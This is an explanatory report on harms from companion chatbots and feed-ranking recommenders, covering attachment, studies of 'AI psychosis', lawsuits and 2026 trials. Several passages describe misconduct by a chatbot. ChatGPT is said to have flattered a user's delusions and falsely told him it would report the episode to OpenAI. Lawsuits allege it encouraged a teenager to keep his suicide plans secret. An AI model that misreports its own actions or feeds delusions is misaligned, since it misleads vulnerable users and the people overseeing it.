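Users who become attached to a chatbot can also feel responsible for it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on Replika in which emotionally dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health that also found emotional dependence. However, people who post about their troubles on Reddit may not be typical users, and researchers have not established by experiment how much human-like design makes people dependent.

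Long conversations add another problem because a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, along with its instructions and any saved memories. If it has agreed with a strange theory for a thousand messages, most of the text it uses to generate the next reply supports the theory. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The company has also said that warning signs can be subtle and spread across many messages, so a filter that checks one message at a time may miss them.

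Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes how ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realized after nearly a month that none of it was true, he asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, and it falsely replied that it would pass the conversation to the company for review.

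When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, the tools repeatedly flagged them. This suggests the company could have detected the problem. But this is one conversation, and Adler chose it because he knew it had gone badly.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such delusions arise when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively, the chatbot produces false statements, and its sycophancy reinforces the person's response to them. The paper calls this mechanism provisional. It would explain why the same product can be harmless for most people and dangerous for a few.

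### How companies gain from attachment

A company earns more from a chatbot if people keep using it, but more hours of use don't always bring in more money. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether he chats for one hour or fifty, and the longer use costs the company more in computing. With subscriptions, a company therefore gains mainly by keeping customers from leaving. Long use brings in money more directly with advertising, because the company can show more ads.

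A company can act on this incentive without wanting anyone to become dependent. When OpenAI tests new versions, it measures how much people use each one as well as how they rate it. If one version leads lonely users to come back more often, that can look like evidence of a better product.

Fang and colleagues cite a finding that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that companionship itself keeps customers. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed Character.AI users for about a year. They found that people who used it most intensively at the start were more likely to stay, but those who mainly wanted companionship were no more likely to stay than others.

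### How many people are affected

About three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month, according to a nationally representative survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. The first figure includes teenagers who tried a companion only once. Fewer rely on companions for support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, puts the share who use them for emotional or mental health support at 12 percent, based on a survey of 1,060 teenagers.

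OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the total of 800 million weekly users reported in *ChatGPT*, an article by the German technology news site heise.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
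|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three numbers can't be added together to get about 3 million people, because some users show more than one sign. The numbers also include false alarms. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are in crisis, and a detector flags 90 percent of them and one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly. OpenAI doesn't give its actual error rates, but it acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that small differences in method can change the results a lot.

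The first two rows show how many people a badly designed reply could affect, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's psychotic episode or suicidal thoughts. People have both without chatbots, and a product with 800 million users will reach many of them. The third row is closer to an ordinary-use harm, since nobody could be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But OpenAI could only look for signs of attachment in what users wrote, and could not check whether they had stopped seeing their friends.

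Further training changed how GPT-5 responded to users' emotional reliance on it. OpenAI's automated grader judged that an earlier version met the company's standard in 50 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations on the subject, and that the updated version did so in 97 percent. OpenAI wrote both the tests and the standard, and clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But an improvement this large suggests that the earlier behaviour was avoidable.

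### A randomized trial of ChatGPT

OpenAI and MIT's Media Lab ran two linked studies of how ChatGPT affects its users. In one, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups should reflect these conditions.

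Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, socialized less with other people and depended more on the chatbot. Fang and colleagues did not randomize how long people used it, so people who were already withdrawing from their friends may have had more time to chat. The researchers adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, which predicted loneliness at the end far better than daily use did. That adjustment can't account for something that happened during the month, such as a break-up.

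The randomized comparisons had more mixed results, and they contradict the idea that people become more dependent the more emotional a chatbot is. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, and the engaging voice reduced dependence more. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

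However, the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with the same amount of use therefore misses any harm the voice causes by increasing use. The apparent benefits of voice also faded among the heaviest users.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, as did time spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the holidays. Participants had an average age of 40, most had never used a companion chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a 15-year-old who talks to a Character.AI character for hours.

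The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most users studied had fairly neutral or practical conversations, while a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Even among very heavy users of the voice feature, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. An average across all users could therefore look reassuring even if a small group were harmed.

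### Following Character.AI users for a year

Zhang and colleagues studied people more like those in the lawsuits. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended later to use them more for companionship and to share more about themselves with them. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, and the main explanation in the data was that heavier users spent less time with other people in person.

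The link was very small. Users whose interaction with chatbots was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, too little for most people to notice.

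The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all in the second survey. They adjusted for well-being in the first survey, but the findings could still mean either that chatbots displaced friendships or that people lost friends during the year and then turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, so their outcomes are unknown.

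### Psychosis in medical records

An average effect close to zero can hide severe harm to a few people, so clinical records are a useful check. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, using notes from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their symptoms, or about one in 7,700 of all the patients.

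The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients. Only three previously healthy patients seemed to have developed symptoms because of the chatbot. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients with psychosis who had used chatbots without apparent harm. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in the illness.

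The true number of cases was probably higher, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had learned of their chatbot use and recorded it. Clinicians may also ask more questions during a first episode, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Worsening delusions may also lead someone to talk to a chatbot more. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o, but general use of chatbots also grew in that time.

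Bergson and colleagues say that their rate of 0.013 percent is in line with OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania. The comparison is weak because their rate is a share of patients over more than three years and covers only cases that a chatbot appeared to worsen, while OpenAI counted possible signs of illness in conversations, whatever the cause. "AI psychosis" is also not an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

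### Benefits, and the problem of who uses chatbots

Chatbots are available at any hour and have no waiting list, and many people use them for support that they might not get elsewhere. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 37 percent of British adults in a poll by the charity Mental Health UK had used a chatbot for their mental health.

Experiments support some of the claimed benefits of companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than writing a journal, watching YouTube or talking to a practical AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a randomly assigned fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, but the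 human pairs had an advantage because they had briefly met in person beforehand.

Other studies have found both benefits and harms. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who are attached to them, cites several studies that link companions to greater loneliness and others in which companions reduced it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research in which users valued the emotional support and the chance to practice social situations, but their online posts showed more signs of distress after they started using companions.

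Part of the disagreement comes from selection, meaning that people who choose companion chatbots differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people are lonely and 1,000 are not. If 40 percent of the lonely people and 10 percent of the others use one, there are 500 users, and 80 percent of them are lonely. Among the 1,500 non-users, 40 percent are lonely. In a survey, users would be twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness.

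Suppose 400 of a chatbot's 500 users are lonely, and a quarter of them stop being lonely because of it. That leaves 300 lonely users, or 60 percent, which is still a higher rate than among non-users. Stokel-Walker cites a German survey of more than 3,000 people in which those who used AI for personal conversation felt more socially isolated. Such a survey can't show whether chatbots isolate people, and it could make a helpful chatbot look harmful.

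Selection doesn't explain every harm. A chatbot can treat someone badly even if he was already unhappy when he sought it out, and a product that attracts vulnerable people needs to be safe for them. The short experiments and the longer studies may also both be right. A conversation can make someone feel better that night, but a year of such conversations can take up evenings in which he might have made a friend. Testing this would require assigning some people to use a companion for many months and others to go without.

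### Lawsuits over deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that Character.AI had designed its product in a way that endangered children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no trial determined whether the chatbot caused his death.

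Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024, and his parents allege that it became his main confidant and then helped him plan his suicide. Stokel-Walker reports their claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, the chatbot discouraged him from letting that happen. Testifying before senators, his father said that the company's own software had marked 377 messages from his son as involving self-harm, but that OpenAI never alerted the parents or the authorities.

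OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death, and said in its response to the lawsuit that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' claims could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and encourage secrecy in another. If his parents' account is right, the case combines an ordinary-use harm with a malfunction, because Raine came to confide in ChatGPT through normal use and its safeguards then failed.

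Other families have brought similar cases. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, several were before a San Francisco court in November 2026, which had not yet decided whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages. The complaints therefore don't represent eight independent investigations reaching the same conclusion.

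The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also accuse the company of misleading the public about the risks. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Arizona's claim that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's published account of the April update supports the claim that its training once made ChatGPT too agreeable, but calls this a mistake, whereas the states allege a deliberate design.

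The states are using consumer protection law, which can address harm from ordinary use because it covers how a company treats its customers and doesn't require an attacker. They are seeking court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages.

OpenAI responded that it already has protections for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. How well these work is disputed. That same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a report that found failures in the alerts to parents. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but a few could still use it for hours. If 95 out of 100 teenagers use it for 5 minutes a day and the other 5 use it for three hours, the average is under 14 minutes.

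## Slow and diffuse effects: what recommender systems did and did not do

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will watch or click. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all use one. As with companion chatbots, people can come to harm by using a feed as the company offers it. But the harm is harder to trace, because a feed consists of thousands of small selections made over years.

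In the 2010s the best-known critics of recommenders warned mainly that feeds would isolate people from opposing political views or push them towards extremism. By 2026 American courts were hearing a different complaint, from young people who said they couldn't stop using the apps.

### How a recommender orders a feed

A large platform has far more posts than anyone could read, so its software first picks some candidates, such as recent posts by a user's friends and videos that similar people watched. Models trained on past behaviour then predict what the user would do with each one. In a simple version, they predict the chance of a click, the minutes of watching and the chance of a reply. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results:

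**score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (time weight × expected minutes) + (reply weight × chance of a reply)**

The post with the highest score goes to the top. In the invented example below, a click has a weight of 1 and a minute of watching has a weight of 0.2. The last two columns show each post's score when a reply has a weight of 1 and when it has a weight of 10.

| Post | Chance of a click | Expected minutes | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 10 |
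|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Cooking video | 20% | 1.5 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Political argument | 15% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.33 | 1.23 |

Raising the reply weight moves the political argument from last place to first and the cooking video from first to last. The user's interests and all the predictions stay the same.

Facebook made a similar change in 2018, when it said it wanted more conversation between friends and family. A points system in its internal documents gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a plain reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. When Twitter published parts of its ranking code in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

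People don't always want to see what they click on. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it picked for them.

### Bubbles, radicalization and shifting preferences

The activist Eli Pariser noticed that Facebook had dropped his conservative friends from his feed because he clicked more often on links from liberals. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he argued that personalization was giving each person a different selection of information, which he called a filter bubble. People had not chosen these bubbles and could not see what they left out. He feared that citizens would lose the shared facts and the contact with other views that democracy depends on.

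In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Tufekci thought YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She suspected that its software had learned to keep people watching by offering them more extreme videos than the ones they started with.

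The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a more theoretical argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). Software built to maximize clicks can learn what people like and show it to them, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thought that people with more extreme political views tended to be more predictable, so a system could push users towards extremes even if it had no understanding of politics and nobody at the company wanted this to happen.

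Russell's argument applies most directly to software that learns from the long-term results of its choices. A system that predicts only the next click is not rewarded for making a user more predictable next month. But in 2019 YouTube's engineers described a recommender that used reinforcement learning, which can take later rewards into account. Companies also test new versions for weeks and keep those that increase use, so they may select software that changes people's habits even if it wasn't trained on long-term results. Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2022) found that a system trained to maximize long-term engagement shifted the preferences of simulated users. This makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that any platform has changed real people's preferences this way.

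### The 2020 election experiments

Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let outside academics design experiments on users who consented. Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, later called the arrangement "independence by permission".

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while the others kept the usual ranking. On both platforms, people with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language. The change had no detectable effect on their political views, their knowledge of politics or their feelings about the other party.

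Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested Pariser's concern more directly. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, they randomly chose some to see about a third less content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. After three months, they found no detectable difference between these users and the rest on eight measures of political attitudes, including polarization and belief in false claims.

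Pariser was partly right about what people see. About half of what the median American user saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources, and only about 15 percent from sources on the other side. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) analysed data on 208 million American users and found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different political news. The news people engaged with was more divided than the news they saw, so their own choices added to the separation. But the experiments did not find the effect on opinions that made the bubble seem dangerous.

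These results apply to one country, a few months and an unusual election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study. The ranked feed in the experiment therefore showed less misinformation than Facebook's ranked feed did at other times. Most participants had also used a ranked feed for years, and three months without it may not reverse its earlier effects.

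The feed experiment did find a clear effect on how much time people spent on the platforms. Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. Ranking by date cut participants' time on Facebook by about a fifth and on Instagram by about a tenth. All of the participants were adults, and longer use doesn't show that people were unable to stop. Still, the recommender affected time spent, which later became a central issue in court, much more than it affected the political attitudes the researchers had set out to study.

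### Separating YouTube's pull from viewers' choices

A personal account such as Tufekci's can show that YouTube recommended extreme videos to the writer, but not how often such recommendations change what people watch, because viewers also find videos by searching, subscribing to channels and following links from other sites.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated viewers, which they called counterfactual bots, to separate the effect of people's own choices from the effect of YouTube's recommendations. Each bot first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat it as that person. One bot then watched the videos the person went on to watch, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real person had. The gap was largest for the people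 who watched the most partisan videos, so their own choices explained their viewing better than the recommender did.

Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. A very small group, most of whom already had strong resentments about race or gender, accounted for most of the time spent on extremist channels. They often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who didn't already watch them.

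Other audits have been less reassuring. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts to look like viewers with different politics. The recommendations tended to match each account's politics, and accounts on the far right in particular received more from channels with extremist or conspiratorial material as they kept watching. This experiment measured what YouTube recommended to accounts that followed its suggestions, whereas Chen and colleagues measured what people watched. Both results could be true if most viewers ignore such suggestions.

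To test whether recommendations change political opinions, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave almost 9,000 people recommendations that were either balanced or slanted towards one side. The slanted recommendations changed what some people chose to watch but had little effect on their political views. However, the experiment tested only a single session, which can't reproduce years of viewing.

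Most of this evidence also comes too late to test what Tufekci saw. In January 2019, under public pressure, YouTube began to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later reported a 70 percent drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Her warning may have been right about YouTube in 2018 and may have helped bring about the changes that made it outdated.

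### Experiments on X

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, provided better evidence that ranking can change political attitudes. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users who installed a browser extension. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and moved them up or down the feed. The researchers didn't need X's permission because the extension reordered the posts in each user's browser.

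After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compared the shift to about three years of change in the average American's feelings. But they measured it right after the ten days, so it may have faded soon afterwards. The experiment also measured the effect of sorting a feed by hostility, so it doesn't show how much harm X's own ranking does.

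Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking on about 5,000 American users in 2023 and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned people to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize. They felt no more hostile to the other party. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change.

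The accounts that people followed seem to explain this. The ranked feed showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists and kept seeing their posts after the ranking was turned off. This casts doubt on what the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram can prove, since they also removed the ranking for people who had used it for years. If a ranked feed has a lasting effect, an experiment that removes it will miss the harm it has already caused.

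X's effect also differs from what the famous warnings described. Pariser expected people to drift apart into separate bubbles, and Tufekci expected each viewer to move further in the direction they had started. Gauthier and colleagues found instead that X's feed moved users in one political direction. None of these experiments on Facebook, YouTube or X measured whether people became more predictable, as Russell expected. Testing this would require years of a platform's own records of how well it predicted each user's behaviour.

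### Effects on what people post

An experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand people can't detect a change that has already reached everyone. Politicians and publishers notice what ranks well and produce more of it, and a user who switches to a chronological feed will still see that material.

Facebook's own research contained evidence of this. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and to American regulators. A 2019 document among them described complaints by European political parties about Facebook's new points system. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to shift its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative.

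That estimate came from people who had a reason to blame Facebook for their own choices, and Polish politics was becoming more bitter anyway. But a randomized experiment on individual users would have missed the effect, because both groups would have received the party's negative posts.

The disclosures also give some support to the worry about radicalization. In 2019 a Facebook researcher created an account for a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina. Within days, the platform was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers. One test account can't show how many people joined such groups. But a group surrounds its members with other believers, so recommending one may matter more than recommending a video.

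### What Instagram's research found about teenagers

The documents that drew the most attention were about Instagram. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Other research found that among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced them to Instagram.

Facebook objected that the one-in-three figure referred to girls who already had problems with their body image, and that some of the research involved only a few dozen teenagers. It also said that, of twelve problems such as loneliness and anxiety, body image was the only one where more of the girls who struggled with it said Instagram made it worse than said Instagram made it better. These are fair points about the numbers. Teenagers may also be wrong about why they feel as they do, so their answers can't establish that Instagram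 was the cause.

The documents matter more as evidence of what the company knew. Its researchers had asked about a harm that the public debate on recommenders mostly overlooked, and had told their colleagues it was real. According to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the state investigation that led to the largest case against Meta followed newspaper reports based on this research.

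### Self-harm content and contact with predators

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she had liked, saved or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. After examining her feed in detail, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded in 2022 that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the platforms' algorithms had led to binges of such material, some of which she had not asked for.

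The ranking formula can produce this result without malfunctioning. If a depressed girl lingers on posts about self-harm, the predicted watch time for similar posts rises, and the system shows her more of them. A filter can remove posts that break the rules, but many of the posts may be merely sad, and the harm comes from seeing hundreds of them. Walker found that the feed had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", but he did not say it was the only cause.

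Recommenders also suggest people to follow, which can help attackers, in this case adults who want to abuse children, find victims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission presented in court an internal Instagram report from 2019. The report found that children made up 27 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to adults it had identified as likely groomers, compared with 7 percent of those it recommended to adults in general. This would be expected of software that predicts whom a person will want to follow, since groomers follow many children.

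### The trials of 2026

For many years, American law made it hard to sue platforms over such harms. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, companies aren't legally responsible for what their users post. Lawyers for young users therefore sued over the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains.

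The plaintiff in the first of these trials was a 20-year-old Californian whom the court called K.G.M. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, constantly compared herself with others, and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems.

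In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 percent. MLex, citing her lawyers, reported that the jurors deliberated for nine days and split 10 to 2. TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jury found that the company had been negligent in the design or operation of the platform, that it had failed to warn of a danger, and that each failure was "a substantial factor" in harming K.G.M. A substantial factor need not be the main cause, and the form included no questions about addiction or any particular feature. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the recommender did more harm than the notifications or the beauty filters.

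The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July. The next teenager due for trial settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap. He then dropped his case against Meta days before the trial was to begin (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). Two more teenagers had settled with all four companies by early November. Snap settled last, after jury selection had begun (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

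State governments obtained much larger sums:

| Case | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict in March, $6 million; Meta is appealing |
| New Mexico against Meta, over harm to children | Jury verdict in March, $375 million; the judge added $567 million in August; Meta said it would appeal |
| 52 attorneys general of states and territories against Meta | Settlement in August, up to $17.1 billion, with no admission of wrongdoing |
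| Three further teenagers against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap | Settlements, and one claim against Meta dropped |
| First school district chosen for trial | Settled with all the companies |

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about safety. It also found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram (Ortutay and Yu, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). The judge set aside $420 million for treating young people. He also capped the hours that people under 17 can spend on Meta's platforms (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). A $25 billion New Mexico penalty in October concerned privacy and hate speech instead (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial*, 2026).

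About $5 billion of the $17.1 billion depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar restrictions. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' late-night access and daily use, hide like counts by default and let teenagers switch to a chronological feed. The agreement does not restrict infinite scroll, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) point out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Judging by the 2020 experiment, a chronological feed could noticeably reduce use, but only for teenagers who choose it.

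In a separate Tennessee case, which Meta also settled, Instagram's top data scientist testified that its goal was for teenagers to open the app more often, not to spend more time in it, though he admitted that their time had risen, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. That goal offers little reassurance if the complaint is that teenagers can't stop checking. Another executive told the jury that she couldn't rule out addiction but had seen evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*.

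The settlements are weak evidence that social media caused harm. A company may pay to avoid an unpredictable jury, and $17 billion is less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue. The fact that one plaintiff dropped his case doesn't show that the other cases were baseless. The verdicts are stronger evidence because jurors heard both sides, but the Los Angeles jury considered only one young woman's case. Researchers disagree about whether social media has harmed teenagers in general.

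### The dispute over teenage mental health

Between 2011 and 2021, the share of American high school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 to 57 percent in a large government survey. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt attributes much of the decline in teenagers' mental health to childhood moving onto smartphones in the early 2010s. He argues that phones and social media cost children sleep, attention and time with friends, and that social media harms girls in particular. He wants to keep children off social media until they are 16.

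The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a *Nature* review of the book that the evidence doesn't support this explanation. Hundreds of studies have looked for large effects and mostly found either no effects or small and mixed ones. She argued that when heavy users are unhappier, it is often because unhappy teenagers use social media more. She pointed to other possible causes, such as economic hardship, violence and the opioid epidemic, and worried that blaming phones would distract from them. But she agreed that the platforms need considerable reform.

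Part of the disagreement is about which teenagers and technologies to measure. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use was associated with at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt objects that this combines boys with girls and television with social media. For girls and social media alone, he puts the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.2. Even the higher correlation doesn't establish whether the unhappiness or the social media use came first.

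Experiments have found small effects on users' emotional state. Before the 2020 election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who stopped for only one week. The benefit of leaving Instagram seemed concentrated among women under 25, which fits Haidt's view, although the researchers had not planned that comparison as their main test.

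Haidt mainly objects that such experiments remove one person from a network that everyone else still uses. A girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay may feel better because she sleeps more, but worse because she misses their plans. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this problem among American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if others kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up.

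Facebook opened to different colleges at different times from 2004, which allows a rare comparison between whole communities. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) found that the site's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This supports Haidt's view of social media but provides little evidence about recommenders, because Facebook then consisted largely of profile pages and the researchers thought students were mainly suffering from comparing themselves with others.

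### Why both false alarms and missed harms are likely

Suppose a feed makes its users unhappier by 0.005 standard deviations a month. After three months the difference is 0.015. An experiment with 10,000 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about 0.04, so it would probably miss this one. It would need about 70,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Even then, a three-month experiment couldn't show whether the effect would stay at 0.015 because people got used to the feed, or keep growing at the same rate and reach 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect, after ten years.

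Even a small effect can hurt many people if nearly everyone uses the product. Suppose 1 percent of 20 million teenagers are in severe distress, and a feed makes all 20 million unhappier by 0.05 standard deviations. If distress follows a normal distribution, the share in severe distress rises to about 1.14 percent, which adds about 28,000 teenagers. None of them could prove that the feed was responsible, and a doctor who saw ten of them would have no reason to suspect it.

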